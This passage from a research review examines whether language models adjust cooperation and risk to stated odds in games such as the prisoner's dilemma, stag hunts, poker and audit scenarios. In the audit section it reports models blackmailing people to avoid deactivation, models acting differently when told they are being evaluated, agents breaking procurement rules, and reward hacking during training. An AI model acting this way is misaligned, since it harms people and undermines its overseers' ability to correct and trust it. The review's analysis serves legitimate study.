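With the extra points, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost all the time once the score reached 10% to 30%. That fits a risk-neutral model with an independent partner much better than either alternative. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 made no real difference to any of the five models tested, which is also correct because it doesn't change the thresholds.

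For Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma, the switching point moved with the payoffs roughly as calibration requires. This is better evidence of calibration than the monotone curves alone, since a model that cooperated with anyone "more similar than not" would have kept switching near 50%. More reasoning also helped. Gemini's switch was gradual with little reasoning, but at the highest reasoning setting it was sharp and came at the calculated point of 50%.

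When the prompt ranked the outcomes from best to worst instead of giving points, the models didn't have enough information to calculate a threshold. Their explanations show that they filled in numbers themselves, usually the standard payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, and calculated from those. An agent told only that betrayal would be "bad" may also be relying on payoffs that nobody gave it.

### Claude Haiku's reversal

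If every reply had fully cooperated or fully defected, chance alone would produce a fall as large as Claude Haiku 4.5's only about 0.3% of the time. Replies that mix the two actions vary less, so they would make that probability even lower. But eleven scores give 55 pairs to compare, and the widest gap among them will sometimes be large by chance. A strict correction for 55 comparisons raises the 0.3% to about 17%.

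Claude's cooperation again rose and then fell at very high scores when the researchers added the extra points for cooperation. This repetition is more convincing because a chance result would be unlikely to recur in the same part of the curve.

Neither causal nor evidential decision theory can make cooperation rise and then fall as the score increases. A causal reasoner always defects, and an evidential one switches once, from defecting to cooperating. Even a model that followed each theory half the time would never cooperate less as the score increased. For that to happen, the score has to affect which theory the model uses.

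Claude's published explanations suggest that this happened. In one reply at 80%, Claude calculated that cooperating would earn 1.6 points and defecting 1.4, and chose to cooperate. The figure of 1.4 assumes that a dissimilar partner does the opposite. If that partner acted independently and defected, the figure would be 1.0. In another reply at 80%, Claude used the causal argument and defected. In a reply at 100%, it reasoned that both players were identical, that defecting was better for each, and that both would therefore defect. The evidential case for cooperating is strongest at 100%, where cooperating would earn 2 points and defecting 1. Calling the players identical may have reminded Claude of the textbook argument about two perfectly rational players, but a few explanations can't establish that.

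The reversal also depended on the wording, even when the prompts gave nearly the same information. When the prompt said the score came from a named test that both agents had taken, Claude's cooperation rose steadily with the score and was high from 60% upwards. When the prompt stated how different the partner was instead of how similar ("20% different" instead of "80% similar"), Claude defected at every score.

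The same change made Gemma stop cooperating unless the partner was 0% different and made DeepSeek cooperate slightly less, but it hardly affected Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini. This matters because warnings about adversaries usually state the chance that a partner is bad. A model may be more cautious when told that 10% of partners are adversaries than when told that 90% are honest.

### When the score is missing or meaningless

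Kundu and colleagues suggest that a mention effect explains why Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the similarity score was unavailable. But the prompt also said that the score ran from 0 to 1, so a model with no other information might guess 0.5. An evidential reasoner is indifferent at 0.5 in this game, so occasional cooperation is a reasonable response to the missing score.

A better experiment used scores that carried no information about how the partner would play. The researchers told the models that an outside process had flipped a coin or rolled a die many times for each agent, and that the score measured how often the two random sequences matched. A model should therefore treat a score of 90% the same as one of 10%. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised this, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the sequences matched perfectly. Gemini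 and Claude responded to the random scores much as they did to the others, although the researchers urged them in the prompt to think hard about whether the matching test was relevant.

A monotone curve is therefore evidence that a model responds to a number, but not necessarily that it accounts for what the number measures. In a marketplace, an agent that fails to do so might trust a seller because of a high "reliability score" that has nothing to do with fraud.

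### The same scores in other games

Kundu and colleagues ran four more games with Gemini, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemma. The one most like the adversary problem is a stag hunt. Two players who both hunt the stag get 5 each, a player who hunts it alone gets 0, and hunting the hare always yields 3. The threshold probability of the partner hunting the hare is (5 − 3)/(5 − 0), or 40%. If a dissimilar partner hunts the hare, a model should therefore hunt the stag only when the similarity score is above 60%. Even a causal reasoner can use the score here, because the best action depends on what the partner is likely to do.

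Without a score, the models usually hunted the stag. Low scores made them more cautious, as one would expect. Claude reacted to the widest range of scores, hunting the stag less often at every score below 80% than without a score. Yet it still hunted the stag at least half the time, even at a score of 0%. That would be a serious mistake against a partner who was sure to do the opposite, but sensible against an independent partner who was likely to hunt the stag.

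GPT-5.4 mini, whose curve had been flat in the prisoner's dilemma, was the only model with a non-monotone curve in the stag hunt. Kundu and colleagues could not explain this shape with game theory. The prompt didn't specify what a dissimilar partner would do, so GPT-5.4 mini's beliefs about its partner might have changed oddly as the score rose. Telling the model the chance that its partner is a program that always hunts the hare would rule this out.

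In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, they each get 0 points, and if both go straight, they each lose 10. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 point and the other gains 1. Without a score, most models swerved 90% of the time, which is the equilibrium because when the other driver goes straight 10% of the time, swerving and going straight both lose 0.1 points on average.

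Most models jumped to swerving every time when they were given a similarity score, almost regardless of its value. Under the researchers' formal model of similarity-based reasoning, the swerve rate should change much more gently, from 90% at a score of 0% to about 97% at 50% and 100% at 100%. The models seem to have reacted more to the mention of similarity than to its degree. Claude was an exception and swerved only 70% to 90% of the time at scores below 80%.

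Gemma never swerved at a score of 0%. That makes sense if a completely dissimilar partner does the opposite, because the partner will then swerve when Gemma doesn't. But in the prisoner's dilemma with extra points, Gemma switched at scores that fit a partner who chooses independently. It seems to have treated dissimilarity differently in the two games, or at least to have treated 0% as a special case.

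The public goods game shows most clearly that calibration in one game may not carry over to another. Each of three players has 1 point and can contribute it to a pool. The pool grows by half, and the players share it equally. A player who contributes gets back 0.5 of their own point and so loses 0.5, while each partner who contributes adds 0.5 to everyone's share. If each partner has a chance b of following the model's choice and otherwise acts independently, contributing raises what the model receives from its two partners by an average of 2 × 0.5 × b, or b points. This gain is larger than the 0.5-point loss when b is above 50%, the same threshold as in the prisoner's dilemma.

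Only Gemini contributed at high rates at scores of 60% and above. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, Gemma contributed only at a score of 100%, and Claude never contributed. Kundu and colleagues point out that at a score of 50%, there is only a 25% chance that both partners will follow. But each partner's contribution is worth the same whether or not the other contributes, so the average payoff depends only on how many partners follow on average. A model maximising its expected points therefore has no reason to wait until both are likely to follow.

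In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices are equal, each seller earns that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. A seller can earn more by slightly undercutting the other, but two sellers certain to choose the same price should both choose 5. DeepSeek's choices mostly followed its pattern in the prisoner's dilemma, except that it chose low prices at a score of 100%. Like Claude's reversal, this happened where the evidential argument for cooperating is strongest. Gemma, by contrast, cooperated only at 100%, and then only about 60% of the time.

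### Warnings without odds

Real warnings about adversaries often don't include a probability. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested the effect of such a warning on groups of 4, 8 or 16 copies of a Qwen3 model. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50, and the group had 50 rounds to settle on one of those numbers. The agents had no reason to prefer any number over another. One prompt warned that the network might contain malicious agents trying to prevent agreement, and the other said that everyone was honest. All the agents were in fact honest under both prompts.

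Groups of Qwen3-14B agents agreed on a valid number in 75% of the runs with the assurance and 59% of the runs with the warning. The groups with the assurance also agreed in about half the time. Most failures happened because the groups ran out of time.

The more successful prompt in Berdoz and colleagues' experiment states that there are no malicious agents, though they describe it as not mentioning such agents. The experiment therefore compares an unspecified risk with a stated risk of zero, so it can't isolate the effect of mentioning malicious agents.

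### Adversaries the agents don't know about

*Be Careful Who You Trust* varies the number of players who work against a group, but doesn't tell the group. In its main setting, five copies of a model play a stag hunt in which at least three must hunt the stag to catch it. A successful stag hunter gets 4, an unsuccessful one gets 0, and hunting the hare always yields 2. The agents choose in turn, each announcing its action and a reason for it.

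The software secretly corrupts between one and four of the agents. It switches a corrupted agent's choice from stag to hare, or from hare to stag, then has the model write a reason for the new action so that later agents see nothing unusual. The agents do not know how many are corrupted or which ones. Their only hint is an instruction to consider whether they trust the others' reports.

If everyone intends to hunt the stag, an honest agent that knew how many of the five players were corrupted should switch sharply from stag to hare between 40% and 60% corruption. With two corrupted players (40%), the three honest ones can still succeed together. With three (60%), only two honest players remain, which is too few.

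The seven models in the experiment showed no such sharp change. With one of the five agents corrupted, enough agents originally chose the stag for the hunt to succeed in 97% of rounds. With four corrupted, enough still chose it in 78% of rounds, but the hunt succeeded in only 12% because the software changed some of their choices. The software's changes therefore caused much more of the drop in success than the agents' growing caution did.

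Honest agents scored lower because of this persistence, averaging 1.70 points at 60% corruption and 1.44 at 80%, when always hunting the hare would have earned them 2. The agents were given no odds, so these scores don't show a failure to use them. They did respond to the earlier reports they could see. An agent was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose the stag when all of those reports were of stag hunting than when none were. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that the reports caused the choices.

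The paper also compares the choices with a payoff-based cutoff. In the five-player game, an agent should hunt the stag if it expects each other player to do so with at least about 39% probability, because the chance that two or more of the other four will join is then one half. Applied to simple estimates from the public reports, such a cutoff matched about 83% to 85% of honest agents' choices across all group sizes. The match was highest for GPT-5.2, at 96%, but only about 62% for Llama 3.1 8B. Most models therefore behaved roughly as if they had a threshold, but the experiment can't show how they would have used a stated number of corrupted players.

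### Odds learned from play

DeAngelo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini play 15 rounds of the 9/8/1 stag hunt against a program that randomly chose to hunt the stag with probability 1/2 in one version and 7/8 in the other. The model apparently had to learn these odds from a summary of earlier rounds in its prompts.

Playing for itself, the model hunted the stag 36% of the time against the 50% program and 74% of the time against the 7/8 program, so it took more risks with the more dependable partner, as it should. Against the 7/8 program, the chance of a bad outcome is 12.5%, exactly the threshold, so a risk-neutral model could hunt the stag at any rate. Against the 50% program, the stag yields 5 points on average and the hare 8, so a model told the odds should always take the hare. Hunting the stag 36% of the time lowered its average score by about 1.1 points per round.

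A straight line between the two results crosses one half at about a 36% chance of a bad outcome, nearly three times the risk-neutral threshold. However, the averages include the early rounds, when the model had little information about its partner. Some of the apparent recklessness may therefore come only from learning about the partner, which stated odds would make unnecessary.

The names of the actions affected the models' choices more than the odds did. When two copies of GPT-4o-mini played each other, they chose to hunt the stag 61% of the time. When the researchers renamed the stag "Option A" and the hare "Option B", the rate fell to 1%, even though the payoffs stayed the same. By comparison, changing the partner's reliability from 50% to 87.5% moved the rate by 38 percentage points.

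The repeated rounds may explain part of this, because two copies that had settled on the same action rarely left it. But the model must have preferred the safe option from the start. With neutral names, it made only 48 risky choices out of 4,500, and 300 of the 4,500 choices were in first rounds. Even if all 48 risky choices came in those rounds, the model began with the risky option only 16% of the time. The researchers think the familiar names led the model to draw on what it had learned about the game in training. If so, its 61% rate, which almost exactly matched the human rate, is weak evidence of how it weighs risk.

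Short descriptions of the player had similarly large effects. When playing for itself, the model hunted the stag 13% of the time if told it was introverted and every time if told it was extroverted. A developer who gives an agent a friendly personality may therefore change its tolerance of risk far more than a revised fraud rate would.

An older experiment shows how a monotone curve can arise for the wrong reason. In *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024), Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. The models were told to get as many points as possible in the long run. The opponents' moves didn't depend on the models' moves, so always defecting earned the most points, and the correct cooperation rate was zero at every probability.

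All three models instead tended to cooperate more with more cooperative opponents. Llama 2 hardly cooperated until its opponent did so more than 40% of the time, and its cooperation rose fastest when the opponent's rate was between 60% and 70%. GPT-3.5 cooperated 20% to 40% of the time even with mostly hostile opponents. Llama 3 stayed below 30% until its opponent always cooperated, then jumped to nearly 100%. Reciprocity, a tendency to treat others as they treat you, explains these patterns better than a sensible response to risk does. Cooperating could also have been a reasonable precaution against retaliation, because the models were not told that the opponents played at random.

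The same experiment shows that learned odds can be unreliable. Llama 2 soon learned to defect against an opponent that always defected. It kept defecting if it saw only the last ten rounds, but if it saw the whole history of the game, it gradually returned to full cooperation after about 50 rounds. Seeing more of the history made its play worse, a problem that a single stated probability would avoid.

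### Opponents in poker

In poker, how much risk a player should take depends partly on the other players. For *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six recent models play six-player Texas hold'em. They measured how often each model chose to put money into a hand and how often it raised the bet before the shared cards appeared. Each model played first against five copies of itself, then against the five other models, in 30 sessions of 100 hands each.

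Changing the opponents had no statistically significant effect on either measure for Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus or MiMo V2.5 Pro. GPT-5.4, already the boldest model, became bolder, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, already among the most cautious, became more cautious. Against copies of themselves, all six models won about 17% of hands, because six identical players shared the wins. At the mixed tables, GPT-5.4 won 31% and Gemini 8%.

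The models reacted more to the size of the big blind, a bet that one player has to make in each hand. When the researchers increased it from 10 chips to 200 while leaving every player with 1,000 chips, most models entered fewer hands and raised less, though Gemini hardly changed. This may be because the blinds are given as a number in the rules, while the opponents' habits have to be inferred from their play. It is also unclear how much a good player should have changed at the mixed tables, so stable play there isn't necessarily a mistake.

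Models can adapt to opponents who play in extreme ways. In another poker experiment, *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) added programs that always bet everything or always folded, and the models changed which hands they played when these easily exploited players were at the table. Neither experiment gave the models any odds about their opponents, so a model that failed to adapt might not have noticed how the others played, or might have noticed and not acted on it.

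## Stated chances of an audit or of the game ending

A prompt can also state the chance that somebody will check an agent's work, or that a game will end after the current round. In both cases the payoffs imply a threshold probability, so both test whether an agent adjusts its risk-taking to a stated number. An audit is more like meeting an adversary, because an auditor also makes a risky action fail.

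### The deterrence threshold

Suppose an agent can break a rule. It gains G if nobody notices and loses F if an audit catches it, while following the rule yields 0. If the chance of an audit is p, breaking the rule yields on average

(1 − p)G − pF = G − p(G + F).

This equals 0 at the threshold

p* = G/(G + F).

This is the same formula as in the stag hunt, with G as the good risky payoff, −F as the bad one and 0 as the safe payoff. If the agent stands to gain 10 or lose 40, the threshold for the chance of an audit is 10/50, or 20%. At a 10% chance, breaking the rule gains 5 on average, and at 30% it loses 5. Raising the penalty to 90 lowers the threshold to 10%.

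Unlike in the stag hunt, the safe action here is also the right one. An agent that follows the rule at every audit chance has a flat response curve, which is what a developer would want. We can therefore tell whether an agent responds to the odds only if it sometimes breaks the rule.

### Audit chances from 0 to 95%

*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested whether stating the chance of an audit changed the behaviour of Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. It builds on a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues in which models facing deactivation blackmailed the people responsible. The new study added an audit chance of 0, 5, 10, 50 or 95% to the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. As the stated chance rose, harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points, and the models engaged with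 the number more in their written reasoning.

The abstract doesn't give the rate at each audit chance, so a rate could have risen from one audit chance to the next and still fallen overall. It also omits the number of runs and the starting rates. Without the starting rates, readers can't tell whether a fall of 18 points nearly eliminated the behaviour, as it would from 20%, or left most of it, as it would from 90%.

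The abstract also doesn't mention a penalty, and without F the threshold could be anywhere. A model should stop breaking the rule at a 5% chance of an audit if it assumes the penalty is 19 times the gain, at 50% if it assumes they are equal, and at 95% if it assumes the penalty is a nineteenth of the gain. Since no switching point can be called a mistake, the experiment can't test calibration. It can still test whether the response is monotone, because a higher chance of an audit always makes breaking the rule less attractive, as long as the assumed penalty doesn't change with the stated chance.

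The researchers did name consequences, such as layoffs in the engineering team or the deactivation of other copies of the agent. The models generally acknowledged these harms, but their behaviour didn't change consistently. That isn't incoherent, because a harm the model gives no weight to adds nothing to F. To set F, an experimenter needs a penalty that affects the model's choices, such as lost points in a game where the model is prompted to collect points.

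Comparing stated audit chances of 0 and 5% helps to separate the effect of the number from the effect of mentioning audits. Both prompts mention audits, so the mention alone can't explain a difference in behaviour between them. If harmful behaviour fell by 30 percentage points between 0 and 5% and then stayed level up to 95%, the model would be distinguishing only between no audits and some audits, unless it imagined a penalty so severe that even a 5% chance was enough to deter it.

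A model might also take an audit warning as a sign that it is being tested. To check this, the researchers told the models that the scenario was a behavioural evaluation. Sonnet 4's harmful behaviour fell to about the same level as under a high audit chance, R1's fell partway, and Opus 4's barely changed. Interpreting the warning as a sign of a test could therefore account for Sonnet 4's whole response to audits, but it probably doesn't explain Opus 4's.

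### A stated fine with the odds in words

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) stated the fine but described the odds in words. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant and were given instructions to keep costs down and an environmental rule about certified suppliers. The cheapest supplier had no certificate and charged $2,800, while the cheapest certified one charged $5,200, so breaking the rule saved $2,400.

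The company presumably keeps that saving even if it has to pay a fine, so its loss from an audit is the fine minus $2,400. The threshold is then the saving divided by the fine:

| Chance of an audit | Fine | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" | $2,400 | 100% |
| "Possible" | $4,800 | 50% |
| "Likely" | $7,200 | 33% |

At the lowest level, even if an audit were certain, it would only cancel out the saving, so an agent that cares only about cost should break the rule. At the highest level, it should comply unless it takes "likely" to mean a probability below one in three.

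When told that the rule "requires" certified suppliers, with no mention of a fine, Gemini 3 Flash complied every time. Its compliance fell to 34% at the lowest level of enforcement and returned to 100% at the highest. Gemma 4 31B's compliance fell from 100% to 48% at the lowest level. GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick complied at least 90% of the time at every level, so they seem to have based their choices on the rule itself.

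Okamoto and colleagues compare the fall with Gneezy and Rustichini's study of daycare centres, in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. Parents seemed to start treating lateness as something they could pay for rather than something forbidden. But Gemini's fall could also be a reasonable response to new information. When the prompt contains only the word "requires", the model has to guess the penalty, and it may well guess something worse than a small chance of paying $2,400. Telling the model in another prompt that nobody enforces the rule would help to separate the two explanations.

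Gemini's compliance at the highest level also depended on the wording. When the prompt described the rule as "not mandatory", Gemini complied only 18% of the time, although a likely fine of $7,200 still outweighed the saving. A model that only compared expected costs would have complied under both wordings, unless it took "not mandatory" to mean that nobody would collect the fine.

News of a single fine raised compliance more than one would expect from the payoffs. With the rule worded neutrally and enforcement at its lowest level, Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance rose from 8% to 92% when the prompt added that a similar company had been fined, and Gemini's rose from 12% to 80%. One fine is weak evidence about how common audits are, and at this enforcement level the certified supplier wouldn't have been cheaper even if an audit were certain. The models may instead have treated the news as a sign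 that the rule was serious.

By contrast, when the user mentioned an urgent deadline under the same weak enforcement, every model's compliance fell to 9% or less. Part of that fall makes sense. The certified suppliers took at least a week to deliver and the others took two or three days, so a deadline increased the gain from breaking the rule.

The design raised the odds and the fine together, so none of these results shows how the models respond to the odds alone. Each percentage also comes from at most 25 runs, which is enough to establish Gemini's fall from 100% to 34% but not small differences between models.

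### Audits during training

A model can also learn during training to respond to audits, without ever reading the odds of one. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to earn high scores from a reward model, a second model that grades answers. Some of the extra score came from better answers and some from exploiting the reward model's flaws. In an audit, a more reliable grader replaced the score with its own and penalized the model if the original score was much higher.

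The researchers varied the audit chance and adjusted the fine so that the chance times the fine was always 1. Under the standard economic account of deterrence, which goes back to Gary Becker's work in 1968, the three combinations should deter equally, but the rare, severe fine would deter a risk-averse chooser most. The table shows how often two judge models preferred the trained model's answers to its answers before this training.

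| Audit chance | Size of fine | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.8% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| 5% | No fine | 68.0% |

Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. Across the three combinations, a tenfold increase in the audit chance raised the share by about 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5).

Wang, Du and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for this apparent risk-seeking. A rare, enormous fine lets a few answers dominate each update to the model, which makes the training signal noisy. Frequent audits also expose the model to more scores from the reliable grader. In the last row of the table, audits without fines improved the result by only 1.4 points, so they attribute most of the effect to the fines. That is convincing at a 5% audit chance, where the fine added another 2.8 points. It is less convincing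 for the increase from 5% to 20%, which added only 0.6 points, because the extra reliable scores alone could explain that gain.

The model's prompt never stated the chance of an audit, so the experiment can't show how the model would respond if told that 2% of answers are audited. An agent that understands such a statement can take a rare, severe fine into account before incurring one, whereas in training the fine affects the model only through the answers that incur it.

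### How long a game must last for cooperation to pay

Defecting always earns more in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but if the players will probably meet again, cooperating can earn more in the long run, because a partner can punish a defection later. How likely another round has to be depends on the payoffs, which have standard names:

| Payoff | When the agent receives it |
|---|---|
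| T (temptation) | It defects and its partner cooperates |
| R (reward) | Both cooperate |
| P (punishment) | Both defect |
| S (sucker's payoff) | It cooperates and its partner defects |

In this game T > R > P > S, and R and S no longer have the meanings they had in the stag hunt.

The continuation probability, δ, is the chance that another round follows the current one. Suppose the partner cooperates until the agent defects and then defects for the rest of the game, a strategy called grim trigger. The expected number of rounds is 1 + δ + δ² + …, or 1/(1 − δ). An agent that always cooperates therefore earns R/(1 − δ) on average. One that always defects earns T in the first round and P in every later one, or T + δP/(1 − δ) on average. Cooperating is at least as good if

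R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP,

which gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 50%. If the game has a 25% chance of ending after each round, cooperating earns 12 points on average and defecting earns 8. If the chance is 75%, cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns about 5.3.

This threshold identifies mistakes only in games that are too likely to end. In those games, two players who each care only about their own points can't sustain cooperation. When the game is likely enough to continue, they can cooperate, but they don't have to. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that constant defection by everyone remains an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. An agent that defects in such a game may expect its partner to defect too. A test of calibration therefore has to include games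 in which cooperation can't be sustained, and many experiments don't.

### A 75% chance of ending

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments in which language models and ten programmed strategies, including grim trigger, played the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. Each prompt stated the chance of the game ending and told the model to maximise its total score. After each of the five phases, successful players gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them. The table shows how often the two newer models cooperated.

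| Stated chance of ending | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's response moved in only one direction as the stated chance rose, and it changed most between 25% and 75%, on either side of the 50% threshold. GPT-4o mini cooperated most when it had the least reason to, and none of its copies remained by the third phase.

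GPT-4o mini's rise from 87% to 96% may reflect shorter games rather than a misunderstanding of the direction of the effect. With a 75% chance of ending, a game lasts 1.3 rounds on average, so most moves are opening moves. A model that always opens by cooperating and retaliates only after a defection will cooperate more in short games, even if it ignores the stated chance. Gemini's result is more convincing for the same reason, because a rate of 2% means it had almost stopped opening with cooperation.

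The models' explanations are consistent with this. In a sample from the 75% tournament, Gemini referred to the length of the game in 146 of 148 explanations, and GPT-4o mini in only 3 of 10. In one explanation, GPT-4o mini correctly cited the 75% chance of the game ending but still cooperated, to build trust in case it continued.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the mix of opponents shifted as the populations changed. By the end of the 75% tournament, 16 of the 24 players were Gemini, so it was mostly playing against copies of itself. They also tested only three chances of the game ending, so we can't tell whether Gemini would switch near 50% or at, say, 30%.

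### Eliciting the whole strategy

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, avoided the problem with average cooperation rates by asking the models what they would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, instead of having them play full games. They asked each question 50 times, with the usual payoffs and stated ending chances of 1%, 10%, 20% and 50%.

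Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B didn't change their answers when the chance of the game ending changed. This was correct for Llama, which played grim trigger. That strategy can sustain cooperation up to and including an ending chance of 50%, the highest tested. Claude's strategy was too forgiving because it returned to cooperation after a round in which both players had defected. A partner that always defected would therefore earn 5 and 1 in alternate rounds. That averages 3, the same as cooperating, but the 5 comes first, so any chance of the game ending makes it slightly better to exploit Claude than to cooperate with it.

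Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, both reasoning models, came closest to the expected pattern. As the stated chance of the game ending rose, Gemini cooperated less in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and GPT-5 cooperated less after exploiting its partner or after mutual defection. However, neither model's strategy was an equilibrium at any of the stated chances. Llama's strategy was an equilibrium, but it did not change with the stated chance.

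GPT-4o's cooperation after mutual defection went up and down as the stated chance of the game ending rose. It also switched from grim trigger to a looser strategy as soon as the prompt mentioned a chance of ending, which suggests that the mention itself had an effect. Pal and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier experiment by Akata and colleagues, in which telling GPT-4 about even a very small chance of ending made it defect in every round.

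In another test, the payoffs varied and the prompt said only that the game would last several rounds. Each player earned 10 for mutual cooperation, x for mutual defection, 10 + x for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 for cooperating against a defector. The continuation threshold is then x/10, so it rises from 0 to 100% as x rises from 0 to 10. GPT-5 cooperated less as x rose, as it should, while Claude kept the same strategy until x reached 10. Combining these payoffs with stated chances of the game ending would have tested calibration directly, but here the models had to guess how long the game would last.

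In the simplest case, where the prompt said the game would last exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected in the last round, although no partner could punish a defection there. The other four models cooperated to the end. They may not have been trying to earn as much as possible, because in a separate test, being told to maximise their own points made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect almost always. No model behaved sensibly on every test, but most of the models ran at temperature 0, so 50 answers to one question contain less information than 50 independent answers would.

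### Two descriptions of a single round

A game with a 0% chance of another round is identical to a single-round game. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) tested six models with both descriptions, in a replication of an earlier experiment on people. The payoffs were 100, 65, 35 and 10, so players can sustain cooperation only if the chance of ending is no higher than about 46%. The table shows how often people and models cooperated, rounded to whole percentages.

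| | "One round" | 100% chance of ending | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 9% | 27% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 63% | 65% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 31% | 48% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13% | 3% | 23% | 14% |
| o1 | 0% | 3% | 9% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |

People treated the two descriptions alike and cooperated more as the game became more likely to continue. The two Claude models cooperated far more when the prompt stated a zero chance of continuing than when it mentioned no chance at all, and raising the chance hardly changed how much they cooperated. Zheng and colleagues suggest that wording about the future encourages models to cooperate whether or not the game will continue.

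The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 almost never cooperated, which is correct in a single-round game and defensible in the longer games if they expected their partners to defect. The prompts asked the models to play a university student, and each session included games of all three lengths, so some of the differences may come from the role or from earlier games.

### Newer models

Tewolde and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which nearly always defected in one-round games. When the same partners met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round, they achieved 59% of the possible gains from cooperation on average over four games, compared with 7% in one-round games. In the prisoner's dilemma, changing the chance of another round to 70% or 90% made little difference. The threshold for sustaining cooperation with these payoffs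 is 50%, so the models had no clear reason to behave differently at 70%, 80% or 90%.

When partners changed every round and each player could see its new partner's record, players tended to cooperate more if another round was less likely. This response is harder to justify, because a good record is worth less in a shorter game. The researchers repeated each combination of players only three times, so the pattern may partly be noise.

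*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) covers a wider range in a game where players decide whether to give up some of their own payoff to help one another. It varies the discount factor, which is the weight of a next-round payoff relative to a current one. This factor takes the place of δ in the formula, though it isn't a probability. Across discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99, most models cooperated more as the factor rose, and the trend was clearest among reasoning models.

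## From belief to action to randomised play

An agent facing an uncertain opponent has to form a belief about what the opponent will do and choose an action that fits that belief. If the best plan is a mixed strategy (choosing each action with a set probability), the agent also has to play the actions in the right proportions. A response curve combines all of these steps, so a bad curve doesn't show which one went wrong. A prompt that states the odds gives the agent most of what it needs to form the belief, so an agent that still chooses badly has probably failed at a later step.

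### Beliefs inside the model

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Jan Sobotka, Mustafa Karabag and Ufuk Topcu looked for beliefs in the internal activity of three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. Their simplest game had two players, two actions and random payoffs. The prompt gave the payoffs and a history of up to 30 rounds, in which the opponent had chosen action A with a fixed probability. The model had to infer that probability and answer with one letter, without writing out any reasoning.

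As a model processes a prompt, it computes thousands of numbers at each layer. A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each number in a layer by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers chose the weights that best predicted the opponent's true probability in one set of games, then tested the formula on new games. If the formula still works, the layer's numbers contain information about that probability in a form that is easy to read. The researchers call the probe's estimate the model's internal belief. They also asked each model for the probability directly and call its answer a verbal belief.

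The internal beliefs were more accurate than the verbal ones in four of five tests, including guessing a poker opponent's card and finding the odd player out in a word game. The researchers couldn't use an ordinary probe in the fifth test, which was about the secret word in that game. A model's answer to "what do you expect your opponent to do?" may therefore reflect only part of the information it has.

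However, a probe might make an inference itself rather than read one the model has made. To check, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of formula on the raw payoffs and past moves instead of the model's activity. It predicted how often the opponent chose A almost as well as the internal probe did. This takes little beyond counting, so the model's "belief" about the opponent's basic tendency may be little more than a tally of past moves. On harder questions, such as which of two described types the opponent was, only the internal probe did better than chance, so the models had evidently worked something out in those cases.

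### Drift from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule specifies how much a belief should change with new evidence. In one prompt, an opponent of the first type chooses A 28% of the time and one of the second type 63% of the time. Each A therefore multiplies the odds of the second type by 63/28, or 2.25. If the two types are equally likely at first, one A raises the second type's probability to 69%, and a B in the next round lowers it to 54%.

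Sobotka and colleagues compared the models' changes in belief with those Bayes' rule requires. Early on, Llama's internal belief moved by about the right amount. By round 10, the correlation between the models' changes and the correct ones had fallen by more than half, and Llama was reacting too weakly to new moves. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got worse more slowly. These two models could reason before answering, and the researchers could test only their verbal beliefs.

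If an agent keeps its own running estimate of a partner's honesty instead of reading the odds in its prompt, it may therefore give less and less weight to new evidence, including evidence that the partner has started to cheat.

### Acting on a belief

The researchers then calculated what each model would have earned by always choosing the best response to its own internal belief. In about 95% of games, the model would have earned more this way than it actually did.

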